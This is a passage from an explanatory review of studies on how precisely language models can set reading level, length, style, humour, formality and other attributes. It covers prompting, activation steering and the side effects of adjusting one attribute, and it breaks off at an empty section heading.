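Some of the undershoot may come from the study's design. Medical terms tend to be long, so leaving them out lowers the grade even if nothing else changes. Qiu and colleagues also describe a formula grade of 6 as roughly a fifth-grade level, so a model that wrote at exactly grade 5 would be one grade too low.

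The study tested higher targets on only four open models: Llama 3.1-8B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen-3-30B with and without step-by-step reasoning. The targets were grades 6, 9, 12 and 15, where 15 stands for college level. Answers got harder as the target rose, with rank correlations between 0.34 and 0.57, but they fell short of every target, and by more at the higher grades. A 2023 study had found the same pattern in rewriting, where the versions were in a sensible order of difficulty but missed their target levels.

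Qiu and colleagues suspected that the models couldn't recognize difficult text, so they had them sort 200 answers from each of four levels. The models did best on middle-school answers and mostly failed on high-school and college ones, which they tended to place too low. Qiu and colleagues see this as the counterpart of the undershoot, but placing text too low would more naturally lead to overshooting. If a model takes college-level text for something simpler, it should write text that is too hard when asked for that level. The models may be poor at both recognizing and controlling difficulty without one problem explaining the other.

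### An exact number of words

A program can check length just by counting. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 26 models follow length instructions. Its 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, covered open questions, reasoning problems, summaries and creative writing. It combined each task with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese), and three kinds of instruction (exactly, at most or at least that length), making 10,800 requests.

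Let $d$ be the miss as a share of the requested length, so that a text of 90 words has $d = -0.1$ if the request was for 100. For exact lengths, the score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100\, e^{5d} & \text{if the text is too short } (d < 0) \\ 100\, e^{-2d} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A text scores 61 if it is 10% too short or 25% too long. Zhang and colleagues penalize long texts less because a user can cut the excess, while a short text may need more writing.

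On exact lengths, o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, did best with an average score of 75.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed with 61.3 when it reasoned before answering, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0. The other 23 models scored below 60. Upper limits were much easier, and 19 models scored above 90 on them. Those high scores are weak evidence of control, because almost any answer stays under 8,192 words.

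The averages hide large differences between lengths, which the appendix to a longer version of the paper, *LIFEBench* (2025), reports in full:

| Requested length | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 96.7 | 58.0 | 80.9 | 57.0 |
| 128 | 81.8 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| 1,024 | 77.8 | 58.1 | 37.0 | 69.0 |
| 2,048 | 73.9 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 16.5 |
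| 4,096 | 66.9 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 4.1 |
| 8,192 | 16.7 | 36.1 | 39.4 | 1.6 |

GPT-4o's score drops sharply between targets of 1,024 and 2,048 words. It missed the target by an average of 43% at 2,048 words, 70% at 4,096 and 86% at 8,192. If nearly all of these misses were shortfalls, as the low scores suggest, then it wrote between 1,100 and 1,250 words in all three cases, and asking for more had practically no effect. The same calculation gives 1,200 to 1,450 words for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o can produce up to 16,384 tokens in one answer, so its output limit does not explain the shortfall.

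Models miss length targets partly because they misjudge how much they have written. Zhang and colleagues had each model add a word count at the end of its text. In their examples, models wrote too much when the target was short and reported too low a count. When the target was long, they wrote too little and reported too high a count. GLM-4-9B, a small open model, reported the number in the instruction whatever the real length. Asking a model whether it kept to the limit may therefore not tell a user anything.

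A model that reasons before answering can count its words first. In the traces that Zhang and colleagues examined, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an answer, counted its words and revised it if the count was off. This helped somewhat with short texts but not with long ones. Reasoning also didn't help every model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.7 on exact lengths, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, scored 54.3, and o1-mini scored slightly below GPT-4o. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't explain o3-mini's lead, which may also come from how OpenAI trained it. Another remedy is to have an outside program count the words and send the text back, which avoids relying on the model's own count.

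Models also miss length targets for reasons that have little to do with counting. When asked for 8,192 words, they refused or stopped early in more than 10% of cases on average. 21 of the 26 models followed the requested length less closely when the source text in the prompt was longer, which may explain why most models scored lowest on summaries.

### Continuing a human text

A user can also set a target by example. If the user gives a model the first half of an article and asks it to continue in the same style, a program can measure the second half that the human author wrote and use those measurements as the target.

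*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) tested 16 models, from OpenAI's older davinci-002 to GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model received the first 500 words of English or Czech texts from many genres. For English, the paper measured style on six dimensions, which the linguist Douglas Biber derived in 1988 by finding which of 67 grammatical features tend to occur together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in contracts, so they belong to a dimension that runs from narrative to non-narrative.

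Human authors don't keep their style constant either. In the English texts, second halves were on average 1.5 points less "involved" (conversational and personal) than first halves. Milička and colleagues therefore scale each model's drift by the variation between human halves:

$$b = \frac{\text{average of (human second half} - \text{model's continuation)}}{\text{standard error of (human second half} - \text{human first half)}}$$

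A value near 0 means that the model stayed close to the human style on average. Large values are harder to interpret because a standard error describes the uncertainty of an average and shrinks as the collection of texts grows. A score of $b = 40$ therefore doesn't mean that a model drifts 40 times as far as a human author. The dependence on the collection also weakens the comparison between languages. The best overall score in Czech, from Claude 3 Opus, was close to 40, about as bad as the worst ones in English, but the Czech test used a different collection and eight dimensions instead of six. Some models could not produce usable Czech texts at all, which is better evidence that Czech is harder.

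In English, the models kept the level of narrativity fairly well. They had the most trouble with references that depend on the situation, such as "here" or "yesterday", and all shifted towards explicit references that don't. Heylighen and Dewaele's formality score uses a similar contrast, so a model that makes this shift may also sound more formal than the text it continues.

The base version of Llama 3.1-405B came closest to the targets overall. A base model has learned only to continue text and has not been trained further to act as an assistant. davinci-002, also a base model, did very well on situation-dependent reference, where most others failed. These results suggest that training as an assistant makes a model worse at matching styles it could match before. But the prompts also differed, since the base models simply continued the text while the assistants were told to write at least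 five thousand words in the same style.

An average drift near 0 can also hide errors that cancel out. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, looked at the spread as well as the average. They had open models from the Llama and Mistral families continue hundreds of thousands of news articles and millions of Wikipedia articles, and answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", an online forum for simple explanations. These are the Flesch-Kincaid grades for the first two:

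| Texts | Average grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| News, human | 12.6 | 8.2 |
| News, Llama 2-70B | 12.7 | 2.1 |
| News, Llama 3.3-70B | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Wikipedia, human | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2-70B | 12.4 | 2.1 |

Llama 2 matched the average grade of human news almost exactly, but with only a quarter of the spread. The true difference in spread is probably smaller, because Ju and colleagues calculated these grades without first removing lists and fragments, and a few badly formatted articles with enormous "sentences" can inflate a standard deviation. On Wikipedia, the spread fell only from 2.7 to 2.1. The prompt may also have narrowed the spread, since it asked for the same "well-structured and informative" style for every article.

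Sentence structure also became less varied on nearly every measure. Sentences with a whole clause as their subject, such as "That she resigned surprised everyone", are grammatical but unusual in English, and they probably became rarer. Models tended to exaggerate the style of the source, so the averages did not all move towards one neutral style. News and Wikipedia text became more complex, while the forum's simple explanations became even simpler.

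The news figures are also relevant to the reading-level test. Both 70B Llama models wrote news at grade 12 or above without a target grade. Qiu and colleagues tested the higher grades on smaller models, but it still seems unlikely that the answers to health questions fell short because the models couldn't write long sentences and long words. Patients' questions probably lead the models to use plain language, and a target grade in the prompt only partly overrides that.

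### What makes a target easy or hard

These attributes can't be ranked on a common scale because each test has its own units and models. Small counts tend to be easier than large ones. Llama wrote the right number of sentences in all three of the examples Elgaar and Amiri print that specify one, while most models lost control of length somewhere above a thousand words. But some short targets are harder than longer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed by 91% on average when the target was 16 words and by only 10% when it was 256, perhaps because an assistant rarely gives a complete answer in 16 words.

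How close a model comes also depends on whether it has access to what the program measures. A model's interpretation of "two sentences" will nearly match the program's. But "eleven sophisticated words" depends on a frequency list, and a reading grade of 12 depends on a formula that the model would have to apply to a text it hasn't finished. For targets like these, a prompted model can change its writing in the right direction but may fall short of the target or overshoot it, while a model trained on measured texts can learn what text at a given value looks like.

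Models may match a target better when they are given an example than when they are given a number. Llama 2 came within 0.1 grades of the human average in news without being given a grade, whereas most models in the health test missed an explicit grade 6 by more than a grade on at least one type of question. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models, texts and prompts all differed. A proper test would give the same model the same target both as a number and as a sample text, and check individual texts as well as the average.

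## Can models set the degree of humour, politeness or clarity?

No program can compute how funny or polite a text is, so tests of these attributes rely on judges. Some models put five texts in almost perfect order of humour or formality, while others do so only roughly, and most do worse when controlling two attributes at once. The tests from 2026 used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

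### From comparisons to a scale

A judge that only picks the angrier of two texts doesn't say how angry either one is. Zhou and colleagues used Elo ratings to get from comparisons to amounts. The difference between two ratings predicts how often the judge will pick text A over text B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each comparison, the chosen text's rating goes up and the other's goes down. The change is larger if the result was unexpected. With enough comparisons, the ratings settle at values that fit the judge's choices.

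On the anger scale of Zhou and colleagues, neighbouring levels are about 140 points apart, so by the formula GPT-4, the judge, should find a text angrier than one from the level below about 69% of the time. "Let's work on this issue together" is near the bottom of the scale at about 860, "I'm quite upset about this" is at 1,572, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" is near the top at 2,134. Some ratings are odd. "I respect your opinion" is about 280 points above "I'm neither for nor against the idea", perhaps because people often say it just before they disagree. With that gap, GPT-4 should find "I respect your opinion" angrier in five out of six comparisons.

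Comparing every text with every other would take too much work, so Zhou and colleagues rated a library of 300 sentences thoroughly and then compared each new text only with library sentences of a similar rating. Such comparisons are more informative because their outcome is less predictable. In a simulation, this method took as little as a third of the comparisons that other strategies needed for the same accuracy.

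Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure calibration (how close the average rating at each level comes to the expected one), consistency (how little the ratings vary within a level) and range (the distance between the weakest and strongest texts). Range affects the calibration score rather than having its own, because the researchers fixed the lowest and highest expected ratings for each attribute in advance. A model that never sounds furious therefore gets a calibration error at the top levels of anger. They also had GPT-4 Turbo check whether each text answered the question, since a model could otherwise reach the highest level of anger by writing about something else.

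### Finding the right words for each level

The test covered anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness, with 300 questions for each. A judge scored every trait except conciseness, which a program measured by counting words. The models were Mistral 7B, three sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all from 2023 or earlier.

The prompts described each level in words, such as "a little bit angry". For each model and attribute, Zhou and colleagues tried out 20 descriptions on separate questions and kept the sequence of ten that worked best. They also tested GPT-4 with descriptions chosen for the other models, and with ten standard phrases, from "extremely not" to "extremely", for every attribute. These are GPT-4's calibration errors, apparently in steps of the ten-level scale:

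| Attribute | Descriptions chosen for GPT-4 | Descriptions chosen for other models | Standard phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

When the descriptions were chosen for GPT-4, its output was off by less than one level on average. But asking for a "somewhat formal" email is closer to the condition in the last column, where the errors are two to nine times as large. The best descriptions are also hard to guess. For level 3 of formality, the best description was "Highly Inappropriate" for GPT-4 and apparently "neutral" for Llama 2-70B.

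Standard phrases may work badly partly because models treat several of them alike. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* tested this with numbers instead of style. A model had to turn each of ten intensity words into a numerical allocation, and produced only five different typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to exactly 0.50.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models may be worse at this task, but their results don't show a clear trend. From Llama 2-7B to 70B, the error grew for anger (from 0.63 to 1.50), happiness and formality, but shrank for understandability (from 1.55 to 0.70) and conciseness. GPT-4 had the lowest error of all six models on anger, formality and understandability, though on understandability it beat Llama 2-70B by only 0.01.

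### Six attributes at five levels

Labroo and colleagues published a larger test of this kind in January 2026. It covers humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality, each at levels 0 to 4. The main models were Llama 3.2-11B, Gemma 3-12B and Qwen3-14B, open models from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote arguments, story continuations and descriptions of structured data, and GPT-4.1 judged them.

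Labroo and colleagues use a prompt that names the attribute, gives a level such as "1/4", and explains only that 0 means none of the attribute and 4 means the maximum. They did not search for the best wording. The model writes each text without access to the others, so it can't start from its level 1 story and make the next one a bit funnier. To get the levels right, it has to interpret the scale consistently each time.

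For a single attribute, the delivered levels often followed the order of the requested levels very closely. The rank correlation between requested and delivered humour in arguments was 0.76 for Llama, 0.95 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen. For formality in stories, the correlations were 0.93, 1.00 and 0.98, respectively.

Clarity was much harder to control. In arguments, the correlations were −0.02 for Llama, 0.52 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. If a model ignored the requested levels, the correlations for sets of five texts would average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Llama's correlations had a standard deviation of 0.52, so its control of clarity in arguments looks no better than chance. Gemma 3-4B, one of three smaller models in the appendix, scored −0.33, so its arguments tended to get less clear as the requested level rose.

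A likely reason is that low clarity is an unusual request. Developers train assistants to write clearly, and a model that can't write less clearly than it does by default has little room to vary. Stories may leave more room, since the correlation for them was 0.92 for Gemma and 0.89 for Qwen. But for descriptions of structured data, which are often short, Gemma's correlation was only 0.15.

A correlation can also be high even when the steps between levels are uneven. Labroo and colleagues print five arguments that Llama wrote for more online privacy, one at each humour level from 0 to 4. Level 0 is entirely serious. Level 1 already compares internet users to people wearing neon signs and technology companies to nightclub bouncers, and level 2 repeats the neon signs almost word for word. Levels 3 and 4 contain different jokes but don't seem much funnier, so for this claim the model appears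 to have turned humour on or off more than it adjusted the amount.

### Adding a second attribute

Labroo and colleagues then put two attributes in the same prompt, such as humour at level 2 and persuasiveness at level 4. They paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness, because they expected people to see the attributes in each pair as separate. To test humour, they kept persuasiveness at one level while humour went from 0 to 4, and repeated this for all five levels of persuasiveness. These are the average rank correlations in stories, first with one attribute in the prompt and then with two:

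| Attribute | Llama 3.2-11B | Gemma 3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Clarity | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Politeness | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| Formality | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Assertiveness | 0.67 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.91 |

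Every value fell, but by very different amounts. Llama lost more than half of its control over humour and Gemma lost most of its control over clarity, while Qwen's humour and politeness hardly changed. Some values also hardly changed in arguments, where Gemma's correlation for formality went from 0.98 to 0.97 and Llama's for politeness stayed at 0.76.

In another version, the level of the second attribute varied at random among the five texts, which often lowered the correlations further. Gemma's fell to 0.74 for humour in stories and to 0.72 for politeness. The judge had to compare the humour of texts that also differed in persuasiveness, so some of the further drop may come from the judging rather than the writing.

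### Is the loss a fundamental limit?

Labroo and colleagues conclude that their results reveal "a fundamental limitation of naive prompting-based control". If prompting itself were the problem, models with equally good control of single attributes should lose about the same amount when a second one is added. Averaging their results over all six attributes and all three tasks gives a different picture:

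| Model | One attribute | Two attributes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-11B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

Gemma and Qwen perform almost equally well when setting one attribute, but Gemma's performance drops more than twice as much as Qwen's when setting two. Because the prompts are the same, this suggests a weakness of particular models more than a limit of prompting.

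The effect also appears in Qwen, the best of the three models. Its losses on humour were mostly not statistically significant, but its losses on persuasiveness were significant in every task. In descriptions of data, for example, its correlation for persuasiveness fell from 0.99 to 0.90 when the prompt also set a level of humour.

Some of the loss comes from requests that would be difficult for any writer. When Gemma described structured data, its control of politeness depended heavily on how clear the text had to be:

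| Requested clarity | Gemma's rank correlation for politeness |
|---|---|
| not mentioned | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.42 |

Almost all of the loss occurred when the text had to be unclear. If a second number were enough to confuse the model, the loss should be similar at every level of clarity. A typical item in this task consists of an athlete's name, the word "team" and "Georgia". It's hard to imagine five completely unclear descriptions of these items that show five distinct degrees of politeness, and just as hard to judge them. Qwen's correlation dropped similarly, to 0.58 at clarity 0.

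Labroo and colleagues argue that a good control method should match both requested levels even if the attributes are entangled inside the model. This is reasonable as long as a text can have both levels at once. Their test doesn't check whether that is possible, so it can't distinguish a model's failure from an impossible request.

It's also unclear how much a larger model would help. The three smaller models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, had correlations between 0.17 and 0.57 for humour alone in stories, well below those of the larger models tested. But models that controlled one attribute better did not always lose less control when a second was added. When humour was added in stories, Gemma 3-4B's correlation for persuasiveness rose from 0.62 to 0.66, while Gemma 3-12B's fell from 0.97 to 0.69. Labroo and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters and say that larger models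 may behave differently.

### When the instruction becomes more specific

Besides prompting, researchers can control style with *activation steering*. They find a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to an attribute such as formality, then add a vector in that direction while the model writes. They can multiply the vector by any number to try to set the strength of the attribute. Zhou and colleagues compared a method of this type with prompting on three models and five attributes, and prompting had the lower calibration error in 12 of 15 cases.

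SteerEval, a 2026 test by Xu and colleagues, shows where activation steering stops working. Its 72 targets are split equally across three domains (personality, sentiment and language features) and three levels of detail. Coarse targets give only an aim, such as more redundancy. Middle targets add a strategy, such as paraphrasing what the text has just said, and fine targets also require an exact marker, such as "(i.e.,". GPT-4.1 mini gave each answer scores from 0 to 4 for meeting the target, following the rest of the instruction, and fluency.

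Xu and colleagues combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 give 2, not the ordinary average of 3. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three areas:

| Method | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.12 |
| RePS (steering vector trained on examples) | 2.94 | 1.72 |
| DiffMean (difference between average activations) | 2.76 | 0.07 |
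| PCA (main direction of variation in activations) | 1.67 | 0.05 |

Xu and colleagues write that control often degrades at finer levels, but for this model it did so only with activation steering. Prompting was less stable for Llama-3.1-8B. Its combined rating for language features alone fell from 3.14 at the middle level to 2.10 at the fine level, and adding three examples to the prompt raised it to 3.15.

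Activation steering may do badly at the fine level because a vector shifts the whole text in a general direction, whereas a feature such as "(i.e.," has to appear as an exact string. Consistent with this, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that steering succeeded less often on surface features such as emoji and punctuation than on more abstract ones, across 150 targets and three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters.

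Stronger steering can also make the text worse. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) had two speakers, both played by the same model, talk for ten turns. Each speaker had its own random targets for personality traits such as extraversion. Three judges then picked the speaker with more of a given trait, where guessing would be right half the time. When the targets were in the prompt, the judges were right 64% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 65% for Gemma-2-9B and 51% for OLMo-2-13B. With steering vectors, this rose to 77%, 74% and 80%. But the judges rated the naturalness of the steered conversations at 3, 8 and 22 out of 100, compared with 39, 54 and 40 for prompting.

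These percentages are hard to compare with the rank correlations for humour or formality. The targets were random, so some pairs of speakers had almost the same one, and even perfect control would be difficult to detect in those pairs. Still, OLMo's 51% with prompted personalities is practically what guessing would give.

### The right order but too little change

A tester can also measure how steeply the delivered level rises with the requested one. A slope of 1 means that raising the request by one level raises the output by one level, and a slope of 0 means that changing the request has no effect.

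In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to write with a requested degree of pleasantness, from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant). Requested and delivered values correlated at 0.94, but delivered pleasantness rose by only 0.26 for each one-point increase in the request. Texts requested at +1 averaged about 0.19. For arousal, which ranges from calm to excited, the increase was 0.13 per point.

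The measure may account for some of the shortfall. It was a classifier trained on mostly neutral sentences, so it may underrate strong emotions. Kim and Khalid got the same result with a second classifier, but that one could have the same bias if it was trained on the same sentences. They did not have human readers check how strong the emotions seemed.

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing tools, found a similar slope for a prompted model. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B instructions such as "formality: 2/7" and had GPT-5 mini rate the results from 1 to 7. The average slope was 0.32, so moving a request from the lowest level to the highest, a change of six, raised the rating by only about two.

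Their alternative is a slider that acts on the model's choice of words. At each step, a program calculates how likely each possible next token is with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone" in the prompt. It then multiplies the difference by the slider's value, $\lambda$:

$$\log p_\lambda = \log p_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}})$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the phrase has no effect, and at $\lambda = 1$, the model writes as it would with an ordinary prompt. Higher values exaggerate the phrase's influence. If "formal" makes "therefore" twice as likely as it would otherwise be, $\lambda = 2$ makes it about four times as likely, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

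This raised the average slope to 0.61. However, the test ran $\lambda$ from −10 to 10, where negative values push the text away from the attribute. The finished slider only goes from 0 to 3, so users may get a different slope. Raising its limit would not have strengthened the attribute much, because the effect levelled off at about 3.3.

Zhang and colleagues also had 12 people use the tool to reproduce target versions of an email or an explanation. Each version had four required properties, such as a formal tone or a bullet-point format. On average, participants met 3.61 of the four with the tool and 3.31 with ordinary prompts to the same model. The tool also offered menus and switches, but participants made 84% of their adjustments in this task with sliders. The raters marked each property only as met or not met, so the study doesn't show whether the sliders helped people get the right degree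 of a property.

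## What else changes when a model adjusts one attribute?

A model that makes a text harder to read may also make it longer or more formal, even if nobody asked for that. Chang and colleagues looked for such side effects among their four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

### The main experiment

Each of the 2,048 requests asks for changes to three of the four attributes. For example, one prompt asks the model to make a text longer, more formal and less diverse in its language. The prompts also include the instruction that the model "MUST not change anything else", even if the result sounds awkward, so the fourth attribute should stay the same.

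The main results cover four GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, five Llama 3 models, two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and three Qwen3 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Chang and colleagues report o1-mini and o3-mini separately because both models often refused or stopped before finishing.

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 was only slightly better at 0.429. Random values for all four attributes would give an error of 0.770, which is easy to beat. A model that returned every text unchanged would have an error a little under 0.7, by a rough calculation from how Chang and colleagues sample their requests.

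Larger models were better at changing an attribute by the requested amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the larger model was typically off by a bit less than half the size of the requested change.

Orthogonality, the measure of side effects, was high in every model family. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median, 0.718. This corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees between the requested and delivered changes, so a typical rewrite moved about as far at right angles to the request as along it. A change in a random direction would typically score about 0.91.

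The orthogonality score of 0.718 includes both side effects on attributes that the request didn't mention and uneven changes to the attributes that it did. Suppose a request asks for an increase of 0.3 in difficulty, formality and length, and the model delivers increases of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The excess in difficulty and the shortfall in length cancel out along the requested direction, so miscalibration is 0. Orthogonality is 0.63, even though the fourth attribute hasn't changed.

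### Harder text comes out more formal

The clearest evidence of side effects comes from requests that mention reading difficulty but not formality. Chang and colleagues plotted how Llama-3.3-70B's rewrites moved on these two attributes and found a "current" from easy and informal towards difficult and formal. Without side effects, the texts would have moved only along the difficulty axis.

Difficulty and formality tend to change together, and models do worse when a prompt asks them to move the two in opposite directions. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when the prompt asked for both to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when it asked for opposite directions, as in "harder to read but less formal". Chang and colleagues found a similar gap for GPT-4.1, the 70B DeepSeek model and Qwen3-32B.

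In one example, the prompt asked for a more formal but easier-to-read version of a Reddit user's description of a friend's farewell party. Llama-3.1-8B's version began, "The aforementioned incident transpired last night, subsequent to the stroke of midnight." Across the whole text, the share of nouns rose from 8.8% to 22.0% and that of pronouns fell from 20.9% to 8.7%. These two shifts alone add almost 13 points to the formality score. But the average word also grew from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which adds about seven grades of reading difficulty.

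The formulas don't require this. In the museum passage from the first section, replacing the pronouns "it" and "them" with "the gallery" and "the maps" makes the text more formal and also harder, because "gallery" has three syllables and the second sentence gets longer. Splitting that sentence in two more than makes up for the added difficulty:

> The museum opened a new gallery in April. The gallery holds old maps of the river. Visitors often sketch the maps.

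| Version | Reading grade | Formality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 67.5 |
| Nouns instead of pronouns | 6.9 | 79.5 |
| Nouns instead of pronouns, second sentence split | 5.7 | 81.0 |

The last version scores as more formal and easier to read than the original on the two formulas. It also sounds like a children's reading book, which neither formula measures.

A further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B used the same method on the farewell party. Its words also got longer, averaging 1.4 syllables, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. The longer words raise the grade level by about 3.5, and the shorter sentences lower it by 3.9.

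### Better prompts mostly fix the amount

Chang and colleagues tried eight kinds of prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. Some named the attributes, some gave concrete editing advice, and some had the model propose edits before rewriting. Adding editing advice and dropping the instruction to leave everything else unchanged worked best, lowering median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe with every prompt.

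Telling the model to change nothing else reduced side effects slightly, perhaps because the model edited more cautiously. In a later test with the same wording, Llama-3.1-8B returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and these texts had no side effects because nothing in them was edited.

The editing advice can itself cause side effects. Chang and colleagues took the advice from edits that Llama-3.1-8B had proposed. For a request to make a text longer, more formal and less varied in vocabulary, the advice included combining short sentences into longer ones. That raises the reading grade, which the request didn't mention.

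### When one target helps or hurts another

Elgaar and Amiri studied a related question with LingGen, their small model trained on 40 rule-based attributes. They did not look at whether unrequested attributes change. Instead, they measured whether a target for one attribute makes the model more or less accurate on another. If $\text{SE}_i$ is the squared error on attribute $i$, the *interaction effect* of attribute $j$ on it is

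$$\Delta\text{MSE}_{i \leftarrow j} = \text{average SE}_i \text{ with a target for } j \;-\; \text{average SE}_i \text{ without a target for } j$$

A negative value means that the target for $j$ helps with $i$, and a positive value means that it hurts. These are some of the effects they found:

| A target for | helps with | hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | words, characters and syllables per sentence | number of dependent clauses |
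| Words per sentence | total words, number of syllables | |
| Reading time | number of characters, characters per word, complex noun phrases | |
| Share of words that are different | | total words, content words, readability level, age at which people learn the words |

Many of these effects follow almost directly from arithmetic. Words per sentence is the number of words divided by the number of sentences, so giving a model the number of sentences supplies one of the two values it needs. The conflict between the share of different words and the total number of words is also expected, since that share falls in longer texts. Arithmetic doesn't explain why a target for the number of numerals improved control over sophisticated words. Elgaar and Amiri suggest that numerals lead the model towards measurements and comparisons, which use more specialized vocabulary.

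The less obvious effects may be due to chance. Elgaar and Amiri generated 16,000 texts in eight runs and drew 20 of the 40 attributes at random for each run. There were apparently only eight different sets of targets, so the runs with a target for a given attribute also differed from the others in many other targets. With 1,560 ordered pairs of attributes, about 78 would appear significant at the 5% level even if no attribute affected any other, and Elgaar and Amiri mention no correction for this. They also rescaled the results so that the largest effect on each attribute counts as 1, so these values don't show whether an effect is large or tiny.

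### Three causes

Two attributes can change together because their measures use some of the same quantities. If a text keeps its length but has more sentences, its average sentence must get shorter. This follows from how the measures are defined, so it is not a failure of the model. This overlap explains much of what Elgaar and Amiri found, but less of the link between difficulty and formality. The formulas for these two share only the word count, and the museum passage shows that they can move in opposite directions.

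Another cause is that the attributes go together in human writing. Legal and scientific texts tend to be both difficult and formal, so a model trained on them may add formality when a user asks only for difficulty. Some users may want this, because a difficult text in a chatty tone can sound odd. In the test by Chang and colleagues, however, it is clearly an error, because the prompt told the model to change nothing else.

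Finally, *the model may link attributes more strongly than human writers do*, or link attributes that human writers don't. Chang and colleagues looked for such links in Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites, with 128 attempts at each request. They predicted each attribute of a rewrite from the source text and the request, then checked how the prediction errors for different attributes correlated. Several attributes that rose together in the source texts had errors that moved in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model adds links of its own.

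This is weak evidence about side effects, because the prediction takes the request into account and so probably already includes any rise in formality caused by asking for harder text. If so, the leftover errors show how attributes vary between attempts at the same request, not what else the request changed.

### Side effects that only a judge can measure

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that models add links between attributes. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, they gave eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of 13 style words at a time, such as "friendly" or "expert". A judge compared each reply with a neutral one from the same model and picked the one with more of a given trait. The styled and neutral prompts asked for the same length so that the judge wouldn't simply favor longer replies.

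If a style word had no effect on a trait, the styled reply would win 50% of the comparisons. For traits that the prompt didn't mention, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. When Gemma 4-31B was friendly in everyday conversation, its replies won only 16% of the comparisons on professionalism.

Some of these shifts are hard to call side effects. "Expert", "professional" and "informative" overlap in meaning, so a reply with more of one should have more of the others. The judge can also link attributes through its scoring. If it rates warm replies as less professional, the scores will show a conflict between warmth and professionalism that other readers might not see.

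Some effects changed sign depending on which of two traits was requested and which was measured. Asking for helpful replies made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful. In task-related conversations, asking for expert replies made them seem more curious, but asking for curious replies made them seem less expert. A correlation in human writing is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this pattern on its own. The models seem to act out each word in a particular way. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model told to be outgoing may socialize more and help less.

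Naming the neglected trait in the prompt helps, but it weakens the requested trait. For each model and type of conversation, Cho and colleagues picked a strong side effect and added a correction to the prompt, as in "friendly but professional". This moved the neglected trait's win rate 28.5 points in the desired direction on average, but lowered the requested trait's win rate by 13.5 points. Labroo and colleagues found a similar loss of control when they combined two attributes, such as humour and persuasiveness.

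### How to tell the causes apart

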